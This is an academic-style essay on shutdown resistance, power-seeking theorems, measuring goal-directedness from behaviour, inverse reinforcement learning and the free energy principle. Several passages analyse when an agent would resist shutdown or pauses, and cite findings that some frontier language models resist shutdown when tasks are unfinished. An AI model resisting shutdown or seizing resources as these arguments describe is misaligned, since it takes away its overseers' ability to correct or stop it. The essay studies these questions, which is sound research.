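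The count also depends on how finely the designer divides up the states. Thorstad proposes replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move around in but never leave. If the robot's "off" state became nine such states, one of them would have the highest reward with probability 9/12, so the probability that staying out is optimal would fall from 3/4 to 1/4. If agents would enter Dreamland, designers could easily make them harmless. If agents would stay out because they value all its states alike, counting states is a poor guide to what they do.

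A defender of the theorems could reply that a reward function is more likely to distinguish between rooms than between the internal states of an idle machine. That is a plausible assumption about which rewards people write, but it doesn't follow from the theorems. It matters even in the simple example, because if the three rooms always had equal rewards, ignoring the signal would be optimal only half the time.

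Taking control from people goes further than avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Thorstad objects that an agent could seek power in their sense to benefit humanity. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds that the usual informal argument for shutdown resistance needs substantial extra assumptions to support a forecast of catastrophe. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), an agent's options often can't be clearly ranked by power, so results about power-seeking don't predict what it will do. Such results are more likely to predict its behavior if it has a chance of near-absolute power.

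### From optimal policies to trained ones

The first theorems cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. Turner and Tadepalli show that the key property is retargetability, not optimality. They call a decision-maker retargetable if changing a parameter, such as the reward function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

In a Pac-Man example, the player can be killed by a ghost, reach a cherry or reach an apple. If the ghost is worth 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, a maximizer chooses death. Swapping the ghost's value with the cherry's makes it choose the cherry, and swapping it with the apple's makes it choose the apple. Each set of values that leads to death has two counterparts that lead to survival. The same kind of argument applies to a simple learning program that tries each action several times and then repeats whichever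 gave the most reward. It doesn't apply to a program that always makes the same choice whatever the values are.

Turner and Tadepalli also consider Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores rooms and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The first room contains only a key. Suppose an agent maximizes a fixed positive reward for each type of item. Of the ways to shuffle those rewards among the item types, at least three times as many make the agent leave the room as make it stay. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm, never gets the key, so no reward for items can lead it out of the room. They speculate that more capable algorithms will be easier to retarget and will therefore have stronger tendencies to seek power. They also list cases where their results are no cause for concern, including agents whose goals match human interests and agents that are not retargetable.

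Turner has since become much more doubtful about applying the theorems. In response to the suggestion that people could just turn off a dangerous AI, Turner (2022) argued in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that the vast majority of objectives favour plans that avoid shutdown. But Turner and Tadepalli already warned in a note to their paper that the reward used to change a network during training doesn't necessarily become what the network pursues.

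In a later essay, *Many arguments for AI x risk are wrong*, Turner argues against predicting the results of training by counting possible functions. Nearly all the functions that fit a network's training examples give wrong answers on new ones, yet trained networks often generalize well. Turner classes both theorem papers as irrelevant counting arguments.

One reply to the essay argues that if an AI would be dangerous even when training worked perfectly, flaws in training are unlikely to make it safe while leaving it capable. This is a good reason to study optimal policies, but only if the reward designers actually use has a dangerous optimum, which the theorems don't prove. Other replies point out that some systems search explicitly for high-reward plans. Turner accepts that long training on tasks that reward outcomes could be a very bad idea, because it might produce an agent with broad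 goals.

The disagreement is partly empirical. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that one extension to trained agents replaces the assumption of optimality with another idealization, that the agents acquire some goal consistent with their training. It is not yet known whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as a loss.

### Goals that finish and goals that don't

An average-reward goal is never completed, so an agent pursuing one seems to have more reason to resist interruption than an agent with a task it can finish. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step while it works and nothing while it is off. Permanent shutdown cuts its long-run average from 1 to 0, however long it has already worked. A one-off penalty of any finite size doesn't change that average, so the robot should accept even a penalty of a million to prevent the shutdown. If the robot's task were instead a single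 night's patrol with 600 steps left, it would lose at most 600 by shutting down, so it should not accept a penalty of a thousand to prevent that. Once the night is over, it would lose nothing by shutting down.

An average-optimal robot, however, has no reason to resist a temporary pause, because even a pause of a million steps leaves its gain at 1. A robot that must deliver a parcel by noon does have a reason, and so does a Blackwell-optimal robot, because each lost step lowers its bias. The average-optimal robot tolerates the pause only if it is certain that it will restart. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the owner never turns it back on, its expected gain falls to 0.99, and it should again accept any finite penalty to avoid the pause.

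Tasks that can be finished also give an agent a reason to resist shutdown until they are done. *ShutdownMod* (2026) cites *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish. If unfinished tasks are enough to cause resistance in language models, then an endless goal isn't necessary for it. An agent may also have a reason to resist after finishing its task. A robot that is 99 per cent sure it delivered a parcel could still raise its expected reward by staying on to check.

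An agent has a reason to resist shutdown if it expects its goal to go worse once it is off, whether or not the goal has a completion point. A robot whose only goal is to remain in room C can meet that goal while switched off there, even though the goal never ends. A machine that should run 70 per cent of the time can't meet its target if someone switches it off for good. Whether a delivery robot has a reason to resist depends on whether the parcel has arrived, which a model with a single "off" state can't represent. The designer would need two states, "off, delivered" and "off, not delivered", and could then give the first as high a reward as staying on after the delivery.

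An owner who wants an endless patrol could therefore assign it as a series of one-night tasks. Each morning, the robot would have no reason to resist shutdown, as long as its reward for one night didn't depend on later nights. It could still have a reason to resist during the night.

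## Judging from behaviour whether a system keeps a regime

Suppose an engineer finds the on/off machine in a factory, without documentation, and sees that it runs about 70 per cent of the time. A controller may be holding it at that share, or a loose wire may be switching it on and off at random. The two can produce identical logs. The engineer can try to tell them apart in six steps:

1. Choose the variables to record, such as whether the motor is running.
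2. Record long runs from several starting states.
3. Check that the frequencies in each run settle, and that the runs agree.
4. Disturb the system and see whether its statistics return.
5. Compare the frequencies with a passive baseline, meaning those one would expect if nothing were controlling the system.
6. Change the surroundings in a way that would normally shift the frequencies, and see whether the system reaches the same regime by other means.

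The result can depend on which variables the observer records. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues warn in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) that a strongly goal-directed system can look aimless if the observer doesn't record the variable it is directed towards. Conversely, any system that follows a deterministic rule looks perfectly directed towards its own actions. The engineer should therefore record whether the motor runs as well as the commands the controller sends.

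### How long to watch

As before, a fast version of the machine switches off with probability 0.3 and on with probability 0.7, and a slow version with probabilities 0.03 and 0.07. Both run 70 per cent of the time. If d is the long-run share and p and q are the two switching probabilities, the standard error of the share after T steps is approximately

√[ (d(1 − d)/T) · (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) ], where λ = 1 − p − q

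For the fast machine λ is 0, so its steps are independent, like tosses of a weighted coin, and the standard error after 1,000 steps is about 0.015. For the slow machine λ is 0.9, and the standard error after 1,000 steps is about 0.063 because it switches only about 42 times, so its log contains far less independent information. The engineer would have to watch the slow machine for 19,000 steps to get the same precision as from 1,000 steps of the fast one.

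Logs from two runs of the slow machine could easily show shares of 64 and 76 per cent by chance, since the standard error of the difference is about 9 percentage points. With longer logs, the gap would shrink if the machine has one regime and persist if it has two.

The engineer can estimate the switching probabilities by counting. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that if an agent keeps returning to a state, the fraction of visits on which it takes an action converges to the probability its policy gives that action in that state. In 1,000 steps, the slow machine would switch off about 21 times in 700 opportunities, which gives the correct estimate of 0.03 with a standard error of about 0.006.

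The length of the log also limits how precisely an observer can describe a regime. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* raises the problem of telling a goal from a more precisely specified version of it. An observer needs about 8,400 steps from the fast machine, or 160,000 from the slow one, to distinguish 70 per cent from 71 by two standard errors, and with a shorter log can give only a range.

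### Disturbing the machine

If the engineer forces the slow machine off, the probability that it is on t steps later is 0.7 × (1 − 0.9ᵗ). This is 0.46 after 10 steps, 0.61 after 20, and within 0.01 of the 0.7 target after 41. The fast machine's probability of being on returns to 0.7 after one step.

A single recovery can't show this, because after 41 steps the machine is either on or off. The engineer has to repeat the disturbance and count how often the machine is on 41 steps later. About 2,100 repeats give a standard error of 0.01. The effect of one forced switch wouldn't be visible in the overall share either, because the slow machine loses only seven steps of running on average.

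A system can return to a regime without making up for lost time. If someone holds the slow machine off for 100 steps, it then resumes its usual pattern and never makes up the 70 steps of running it missed. A controller that keeps a strict tally might run the motor for 233 steps without a break, until the motor has been on for 70 per cent of the steps since the interruption began. Both machines have the same long-run share, but their recoveries suggest different mechanisms.

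The result also depends on what the engineer disturbs. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint measures robustness by how many aspects of a system one can disturb, and how far, without changing the states it tends toward. A self-driving car can recover if someone moves it to another part of the road, but it may not recover if someone alters critical bits in its computer's memory.

This step has a serious weakness, though, because a loose wire also passes it. The effect of the starting state fades whether or not anything is controlling the machine.

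### Comparing with a passive baseline

For a baseline, the engineer could unplug the controller, or replace it with one that picks "on" or "off" by tossing a fair coin. The coin gives an even split. In bits, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the machine's regime from this baseline is

0.7 · log₂(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 · log₂(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.12

*Optimization*, a page by Dovetail, a research group that studies the theory of agents, describes optimization as steering the future into a smaller region of the state space. One can score this as −log₂ of the baseline probability of the set of states the system ends up in. The machine keeps visiting both of its states, so that set has probability 1 and the score is 0.

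Each independent observation provides 0.12 bits of evidence on average, so a thousand steps of the fast machine provide about 119 bits, which is overwhelming. The baseline for the slow machine should switch about as often as the machine does, such as a chain that switches with probability 0.05 in either direction. Against that baseline, 1,000 steps provide only about 6.6 bits, or odds of roughly 100 to 1. Comparing the slow machine with coin tosses would give 0.75 bits per step, but nearly all of that comes from how rarely the machine switches, not from its 70 per cent share.

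If a machine runs 70 per cent of the time whether or not its controller is plugged in, the divergence from the unplugged baseline is zero, and there is no reason to think the controller is responsible for how often the machine runs.

### Changing the surroundings

Flint compares a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley with a ball accompanied by a robot whose goal is to get it there. Both balls reach the bottom if nothing is in the way. If someone puts up a barrier, gravity alone no longer gets the ball down, but a capable robot can lift it over.

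The engineer can do something similar by making a relay stick so that half of all "off" commands fail. If the fast machine's commands keep their old probabilities, it switches off with probability 0.15 instead of 0.3, and its share rises to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.15), or 82 per cent. A controller that measures the share and corrects it could send "off" twice as often and return the share to 70 per cent. A log of 1,000 steps gives standard errors of about 0.015, small enough to distinguish 82 per cent from 70. Without correction, the slow machine's share would also rise to 82 per cent, but the engineer would need about 10,000 steps to be sure.

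Failure is harder to interpret. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability rather than the absence of a goal. For example, no controller can hold the machine at 70 per cent if every "off" command fails. The test therefore has to use a change that a capable system could overcome.

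They used a version of this step on GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that had to move to a goal square on a grid. They rotated, reflected and transposed the grids and swapped the start with the goal, which leaves the task equally difficult, and found no significant change in performance. But their method suits destinations better than regimes. They stopped each run at one and a half times the length of the shortest path, to filter out runs where the agent moved back and forth, so a model whose goal was to patrol between two squares would have counted as a failure.

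Past behaviour can't fully replace such experiments. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an agent acts on an internal model of the world, and derives bounds on what it will do in an environment where nobody has observed it. Behavioural data alone can't narrow the predictions beyond these bounds, so an engineer who wants to know how the machine handles a sticky relay may have to test it with one.

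### Flint's difficult cases

Flint discusses four systems that a definition of optimization might classify wrongly. The table applies the last four steps of the test to these systems and to the machine with a controller that corrects its share.

| System | Flint's verdict | Steady, matching frequencies? | Return after a small disturbance? | Differ from passive baseline? | Same regime by other means? |
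|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine with correcting controller | Not discussed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Water in a capped bottle | No | Yes | Yes, inside the bottle | Yes | No |
| Drifting satellite | No, but later a limit cycle | Steady, but different for each orbit | No | No | No |
| Billiard balls without friction | No (for balls with friction) | Yes, at a given energy | Yes, if the energy is unchanged | No | No |
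| Universe near maximum entropy | No, or extremely weak | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Daniel Filan objected that some definitions would count a bottle cap as an optimizer because it confines water to a small set of configurations. Flint replies that the target set is no smaller than the basin, and that a molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. The water fits the description of a regime better, because its molecules spend their time evenly throughout the liquid and stirring doesn't change this for long. If a molecule would otherwise wander evenly through a room a thousand times the size of the bottle, the cap produces a divergence from that baseline of about 10 bits, over 80 times the machine's 0.12. So a large divergence from the baseline is not evidence of a goal on its own. The cap fails when the surroundings change, because nothing keeps the water in if someone drills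 a hole in the bottle.

Flint contradicts himself about the satellite. He first says it isn't an optimizing system, because a nudge puts it into a new orbit and it has no tendency to return. Later he gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle. His first claim is right for a satellite that only drifts. Like the frictionless pendulum, its statistics are steady on any given orbit, but a nudge changes them and they don't return to their old values. A satellite that fires thrusters to correct its orbit does have a limit cycle, and could pass the whole test.

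Whether Flint's billiard balls keep a regime depends on which variables the observer records. The balls slow down and stop, but their resting positions vary with the starting positions, and moving one ball changes where they all end up. If the observer records only their speeds, every start leads to rest, even after a nudge. Flint accepts a tree as an optimizing system even though cutting off a branch changes its final shape. By that standard, balls that always come to rest somewhere should count too.

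Without friction, the balls never stop. If their motion is ergodic at a given energy, they spend their time evenly across all the arrangements possible at that energy, and moving a ball doesn't change this. This even spread is also the passive baseline, so the divergence is zero. The same is true of the universe near maximum entropy. Flint rejects that case because nearly every possible configuration is already in the target set, and it scores zero bits on the regime view for the same reason.

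Completing the test changes none of Flint's initial verdicts, although an observer who stopped after the disturbance would wrongly pass the bottle, the frictionless balls and the universe. The verdicts on the patrol and the on/off machine do change, because these systems have no small target set to enter but can keep their frequencies steady against interference.

### Doesn't every system keep its own distribution?

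Any system with a stationary distribution stays in it, so one could say that every such system has the goal of doing what it already does. *Defining optimization*, another page by the Dovetail group, describes the equivalent problem for single trajectories, where one can argue that a system was optimizing for whatever outcome it produced. The group doesn't consider this a serious threat but thinks a good definition has to deal with it.

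A loose wire has a 70 per cent share but doesn't keep it, because the share rises to 82 per cent when a sticky relay makes half the "off" signals fail. Saying that the wire's goal was always "70 per cent with a good relay and 82 with a sticky one" only records what the mechanism does. A critic could extend this list to every other change, but someone would have to work out the mechanism before writing each new entry. For a system that does keep its share, the goal "70 per cent" is a single number that predicts the result in surroundings nobody has tried yet. MacDermott and colleagues mention penalizing complicated goals as one way to avoid the triviality problem, but their own solution is to leave the system's actions out of the variables that its goal can refer to.

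This still doesn't give a sharp boundary. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a thermostat, which can be described as a device that starts heating when the temperature is too low or as an agent that keeps the temperature near its setting. The two descriptions are about equally simple. The Dovetail group accepts a similar consequence, since it counts attractors as optimizers and regards agents as the more interesting kind.

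### Is optimization possible in an ergodic system?

*Defining optimization* also says that optimization is, in some sense, impossible in ergodic systems, because every trajectory eventually spreads across the state space. It concludes that optimization may be only a temporary property of a trajectory. This would be a problem for the regime view, which relies on ergodic measures to make long-run frequencies well defined.

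The objection is correct for systems that preserve volume and are ergodic with respect to it, such as the frictionless billiard balls. In these systems, almost every trajectory spends equal time in equal volumes of the state space, so the system can't settle in a smaller region, and its only regime is the even baseline.

Dissipative systems shrink volumes in state space and can be ergodic with respect to a physical measure on a small attractor, without spreading out over all their possible states. A pendulum clock, for example, keeps passing through every point of its cycle but doesn't spread out over the other speeds and angles the pendulum could have.

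The fast on/off machine is ergodic and visits both states, but it spends more time on than off. A Markov chain leaves the even distribution unchanged only if the probabilities of moving *into* each state add up to 1. In this machine, the probability of moving into "on" is 0.7 from either state, so the probabilities add up to 1.4 for "on" and 0.6 for "off".

"Spreading out" can also mean something stronger than ergodicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ergodic Hierarchy* (2011) lists five levels: ergodicity, weak mixing, strong mixing, Kolmogorov and Bernoulli. If a fleet of robots starts in room A and goes round the three rooms clockwise, each robot spends a third of its time in each room, so the system is ergodic. But the robots always stay together, and the system would have to be mixing for them to spread out over the rooms.

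The objection is stronger for a sealed system. The machine loses heat to its surroundings, and in classical mechanics the machine and its surroundings together preserve volume. If someone sealed them in a box, the power would run out and everything would eventually decay into a uniform gas. Flint acknowledges this and suggests either assuming an outside power source or setting a time limit. For the slow machine, this means averaging over a period much longer than 41 steps but much shorter than the motor's life.

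### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three reasons why the answer is never unique. First, a constant reward makes every behaviour optimal. Second, multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding the same amount to every state, does not change the agent's behaviour. Third, rewards that differ in substance can lead to the same behaviour in a particular environment. Observing the agent in other environments removes only this third ambiguity.

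Cao and colleagues show how large the ambiguity is for an agent that values randomness as well as reward. Suppose its discount factor is γ, and it gets a bonus equal to the entropy of its choice at each step. Then one can pick any number v(s) as the value of each state, and there is exactly one reward that gives both those values and the observed policy:

r(s, a) = ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) · v(s′)

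The table applies this formula to the fast machine with γ = 0.9.

| State and action | Reward if v is 0 in both states | Reward if v(on) = 10 and v(off) = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| On, stay on | −0.36 | 0.64 |
| On, switch off | −1.20 | 8.80 |
| Off, switch on | −0.36 | −9.36 |
| Off, stay off | −1.20 | −1.20 |

Both reward functions lead to exactly the same policy, even though the first seems to show a preference for running and the second gives by far the most reward for switching off. In the second, the large reward for switching off offsets the move to a state of lower value.

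Long-run averages have the same problem. If the owner adds 5 to the reward for each switch to "off" and subtracts 5 for each switch to "on", every policy's gain stays the same, because the numbers of the two kinds of switch never differ by more than one. These changes to the reward are a form of reward shaping.

Wu, Ke and Wu (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with the Average Reward Criterion*, developed a method for inferring the rewards of agents that maximize a long-run average. The observer chooses some features, and the method looks for the most random policy with the same long-run feature averages as the agent. In tests on simulated robots, it recovered rewards with less error than earlier methods. If "on" is the only feature, the method would infer the fast machine's policy from a log of the slow machine, because independent choices are the most random way to be on 70 per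 cent of the time. An observer who cares about tempo has to include switching as a feature. The theory also assumes that every policy gives an ergodic chain, which isn't true of the machine.

This method would give an inferred reward of about 0.85 for each step of running. This suggests a third explanation for the 70 per cent share, besides the loose wire and the correcting controller. The controller may prefer "on" and choose somewhat randomly, without representing the 70 per cent figure.

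The sticky relay can distinguish the loose wire, the noisy controller and the correcting controller. If the noisy controller looks one step ahead, an "off" command makes only half as much difference to its expected reward, so it sends the command with probability 0.40 instead of 0.30. Half of these commands fail, and the machine runs 78 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for the loose wire and 70 per cent for the correcting controller. After 10,000 steps, the standard error of each share is about half a percentage point.

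An observer can also identify the correcting controller by trying to fit a reward to its behaviour, because no fixed reward for running fits both the original log and its behaviour with the sticky relay. With the sticky relay, the controller sends "off" with probability 0.6 when the machine is on. A one-step agent would do this if its reward for running were −0.81, but the reward fitted to the original log was +0.85.

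Cao and colleagues prove that an agent's reward can be identified, up to an added constant, from its behaviour in sufficiently different environments. Their result assumes that the agent has a fixed reward and that the observer knows how the agent discounts. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) shows that two rewards can produce identical behaviour in an agent that doesn't discount exponentially, yet have different optimal policies for one that does. An observer who assumes that the agent uses the average-reward criterion doesn't need to choose a discount factor, but that assumption may be wrong.

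### What measures of goal-directedness can detect

MacDermott and colleagues' measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is based on how well a goal predicts behaviour. For a given utility function, the system is compared with model agents of every level of competence, from random to perfect, each behaving as randomly as its competence allows. The score is the accuracy of the model agent that best predicts the system's choices, minus the accuracy of a purely random prediction. In their example, a mouse can go left or right and moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. It scores 0.28 bits (0.19 nats, the unit they use), while a mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 1 bit.

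With a utility of 1 for each step of running, the fast machine scores 0.12 bits per decision. This equals its divergence from the even baseline, because the measure also uses random choice as its baseline. A machine that never switches off scores 1 bit. A controller that holds its share of running steps at exactly 70 per cent can therefore look as if it is weakly pursuing the goal of running all the time.

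The observer could instead add a tally of running steps to the state and test a utility function that rewards a final share of running close to 70 per cent. After 1,000 steps, the fast machine scores between 0.10 and 0.12 bits per step for this goal, so the measure barely distinguishes the goal from a preference for running. A controller on a rigid schedule, with exactly 700 steps of running in 1,000, still scores only about 0.12. A great many other schedules meet the target equally well, so meeting it provides little evidence per step.

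MacDermott and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated 4 × 10 grid with a cliff along one edge. They widened the goal from one square to as many as four along each of two edges and measured the agent that was best at reaching it. Its score for the true goal fell as the goal became easier to reach. When the algorithm searched for the best-fitting utility function instead, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so appeared to have a narrower goal.

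The measure also describes behaviour only under the conditions in which the observer recorded it. The paper suggests that experiments which change those conditions might separate true goals from ones that merely fit the recorded behaviour. This is especially important for regimes, as the sticky relay shows.

Orseau and colleagues compare two explanations of a moving object in a grid. A "device" moves according to its last move and the contents of the cell in front of it. An "agent" tries to reach one of four coloured balloons, with some rate of error. The researchers start from even odds and use Bayes' rule to calculate which explanation fits better. An object that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent. One that ran in circles for 25 steps counted as a device, with odds of more than 100 million to one. An object that followed the walls also counted as a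 device.

The circles have a simple mechanical explanation, so that verdict is reasonable. But every agent on the list has a place to reach, and none has the goal of going round. The closest description of a patrol is an agent that keeps changing its destination. Orseau and colleagues allow for this, but in their model switches become rarer over time, whereas a patrol keeps switching at the same rate. To test for a regime, an observer would have to add goals such as "a third of the time in each room" and put obstacles in the way, so that a short list of reactions no longer explained the whole route. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) also notes that the method has been tried only in small grids.

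Looking inside the system may help where behaviour is ambiguous. Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small models that read information from a network's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of the grid and some of the language model's planned moves. But the same goal can correspond to very different weights. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* describes training up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. A classifier given their weights did no better than chance at identifying which task each had learned.

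A running tally should be easier to find, because it changes predictably while the machine operates. The engineer could then alter it. If a strict controller's tally stands at 70 per cent and the engineer adds 100 false "off" steps, the motor should stay on for the next 233 steps.

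## Whether an organism is defined by the distribution it keeps

Friston and Ao (2011) claim in *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* that the distribution over the states of an animal or other agent defines what the agent is, and that the agent exists only as long as that distribution stays the same. The factory machine, by contrast, would still be the same machine if its owner changed its target from 70 per cent to 60.

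Their paper is part of the literature on the free energy principle. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) calls the principle influential and controversial. The principle holds that if a system keeps a steady state and is statistically separate from its surroundings, one can interpret it as inferring the state of those surroundings.

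### The argument from existence

Friston and Ao imagine countless copies of an agent, each in its own state. The density of copies in each part of the state space gives the probability of finding the agent there. If this density changed over time, the definition of the agent would change too. They give the example of an organism's temperature, which stays within certain limits; the organism usually dies if its temperature crosses them.

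The Fokker–Planck equation describes how such a density p changes. For a single variable x, such as body temperature, it is

∂p/∂t = −∂(f·p)/∂x + Γ·∂²p/∂x²

Here f(x) is the average rate at which x changes, and Γ is the strength of random disturbances. The first term moves the density along and the second spreads it out. The density is invariant when the two terms cancel. Suppose the body corrects half of any deviation per hour, so f(x) = −0.5·(x − 37), and Γ is 0.02. The invariant density is then a bell curve around 37°C with a variance of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, and the temperature is between 36.6 and 37.4°C about 95 per cent of the time. Without the correction there is no invariant density, because the typical deviation would reach 2 degrees after 100 hours and keep growing. According to Friston and Ao, an agent therefore has to act against random disturbances to exist.

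Friston and Ao describe the result of this action in terms of surprise, which is −ln p for a state with probability p. The long-run average of surprise is the entropy of the distribution. For a machine that is on 70 per cent of the time, being on has a surprise of 0.36 and being off 1.20, so the average is 0.61. Low entropy means the agent spends most of its time in relatively few states, and they conclude that keeping average surprise low is enough to explain adaptive behaviour. An agent can't usually calculate surprise directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of its sensations. It can instead minimize free energy, which it can calculate and which is never lower than surprise.

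Friston and Ao use "ergodic" to mean invariant, but an invariant density across many copies of a system need not match the share of time any individual spends in each state. For example, if there are robots on both sides of a locked door, the density across all of them can stay constant while each robot remains on its own side.

Low average surprise also doesn't explain why an agent would divide its time among several states. A machine with a target of being on 70% of the time and off 30% would minimise its average surprise by never switching off, as in state marginal matching without the entropy term. Friston and Ao produce more varied behaviour by building it into the agent's expectations about its own movements.

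### Fixed-point and itinerant policies

Friston and Ao use "policy" for the average flow through the state space, which they split into two parts. One part climbs towards more probable states, and the other circulates among equally probable ones. If the strength of the noise and of the circulation is the same everywhere, the flow is

f = (Γ + Q)·∇ ln p

where Γ is now a matrix and the antisymmetric matrix Q produces the circulation. Changing Q doesn't change the invariant density. Similarly, the clockwise and anticlockwise patrols both spend a third of their time in each room. Even on this account, then, the distribution over states doesn't determine everything the agent does.

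Without noise, a policy that only moves toward higher value ends at a fixed point. An itinerant policy keeps moving from one attractive state to the next. Friston and Ao argue that optimal control and reinforcement learning can describe only fixed-point policies, and so only agents "who would optimally do nothing". This is too strong, since a robot rewarded each time it changes rooms never settles. Their objection does apply to an agent whose rewards depend only on its state and which can stay in the best state.

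Friston and Ao illustrate the two kinds of policy with the mountain car, a standard control problem. A car has to park halfway up a hill, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up from the valley, so it first has to back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. Friston and Ao give the car a model of the landscape in which friction is negative, which would speed the car up, everywhere except near the parking place, where it is very strong. Real friction is constant, but the car uses its engine to make its movements match the model's predictions. It therefore rushes around the valley until it comes across the parking place, where it stops. It does this without practice runs, although its model already includes the shape of the hill.

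So far the car has a region goal. To make its behaviour itinerant, Friston and Ao add a variable for satiety, which rises while the car is parked and then fades. A sated car expects friction everywhere, so it settles at the bottom of the valley. When its satiety fades, it drives up the hill again. The car keeps alternating between the two places, so reaching either one does not complete the goal. The simulation shows that a designer can produce a regime by specifying how an agent expects to move. But the simulation is not evidence that animals are defined by their distributions, because Friston and Ao chose the car's expectations by hand.

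### Critiques of the inference claim

Most of the technical criticism concerns the claim that such systems infer their surroundings. The free energy principle divides a system into internal states, external states and a boundary between them, called a Markov blanket. The boundary consists of sensory states, such as activity in the eyes, and active states, such as muscle movements.

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, point out that papers define the boundary between internal and external states in two ways. One definition requires that internal and external states influence each other only through the boundary. The other requires that, given the boundary's current state, internal states carry no further information about external ones. Someone who looks at a red car and then closes their eyes can meet the first requirement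 but not the second. The car affected their memory only through their eyes, but the memory still carries information about the car that their closed eyes don't. Biehl and colleagues prove that neither requirement implies the other, and they give a counterexample to the original result that links internal states to inference.

Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, replied that some of these observations are correct but none refutes the principle, because it applies only to systems that meet both requirements. They conceded that early versions of the principle hadn't made this explicit. Their reply defends the principle by narrowing its scope, so the principle's importance depends on how many systems meet the requirements.

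In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) examined whether the principle's conditions hold in simple systems that are linear, noisy and weakly coupled. The conditions held only in a very narrow range of cases, in which perception and action had a symmetry that is highly unusual in living things. Aguilera and colleagues argue that more complex systems are unlikely to meet the conditions more often, but they don't prove it.

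Aguilera and colleagues also object that the principle confuses an average over many trajectories with what one system is about to do. For example, an incubator that swings evenly around 37°C passes through that temperature equally often while warming and while cooling. The average change at 37°C is therefore zero, but on any given occasion the incubator is either warming or cooling, and its recent history shows which. An equation for the average change leaves out this history.

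In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) accepted the derivations as largely correct but conjectured that a version based on paths would restore the principle's explanatory power. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) agreed that earlier papers were ambiguous about how a system's most probable state moves, but argued that the critique misinterprets surprise and free energy.

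These disputes matter less to a designer who simply builds an agent to minimize free energy. Biehl and colleagues say their objections don't affect that approach. They also leave open whether a living organism has an invariant density.

### Growth, ageing and death

Organisms grow, age and die, so the probabilities of an individual's states change throughout its life. As with a robot that will eventually break down for good, the only invariant distribution puts all its weight on the final state, in this case death.

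*Use and Abuse of Entropy in Biology* argues that biological systems are not ergodic, citing death and the way cells use energy to continually build up and break down glycogen, a store of sugar. The glycogen example doesn't support this conclusion. Ergodicity doesn't require equilibrium or equal probabilities, so a cycle that runs on energy can be ergodic, as the clockwise patrol is.

The answer also depends on which variables one records. *A Minimal Active Inference Agent* (2015) notes that a person is unlikely to have exactly the same waking sensory state twice, although core body temperature may be approximately ergodic. A steady distribution of temperature is a much weaker condition than a steady distribution over all of the organism's states. The original argument requires even more. In the version Biehl and colleagues examine, the invariant density also covers external states, so the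 organism's surroundings must be in a steady state too.

Later versions of the principle do not need this assumption. In *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) assign probabilities to whole paths through the state space without assuming a steady state. For example, a frog's chance of having a tail depends on its age, but a single distribution over life histories can include both the tadpole and the adult. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) explains that the distribution over states at any moment follows from the distribution over paths. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) therefore rejects the claim that the principle requires ergodicity or a steady state.

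The path version still assumes that the rule of motion stays the same over the period studied, which Friston and colleagues take to be suitably short. To cover a whole life, it would have to treat slow changes, such as ageing, as part of the state. Because it records the order of events, it can distinguish a clockwise patrol from an anticlockwise one. But every random process with a given starting point, including the decay of a corpse, has a distribution over paths. The path version answers the objection about death by giving up the claim that an agent exists only if its distribution over states is invariant.

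### A stable distribution among survivors

Another solution is to look only at the animals that are still alive. Suppose an animal has a 1 per cent chance of dying at each step. If it survives, it is active at the next step with probability 0.7 and resting with probability 0.3. Its expected lifetime is 100 steps. Out of a million such animals, about 366,000 are alive after 100 steps and about 43 after 1,000. At both points, about 70 per cent of the survivors are active.

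The 70/30 split is a quasi-stationary distribution, which means that it stays the same among survivors even though their number keeps falling. If M is the table of transition probabilities between living states, and δ is the chance of dying per step under the distribution ν, the condition is

νM = (1 − δ)·ν

In the example, the probability of being alive and active falls by 1 per cent in one step, from 0.7 to 0.693. The probability of being alive and resting falls by the same proportion.

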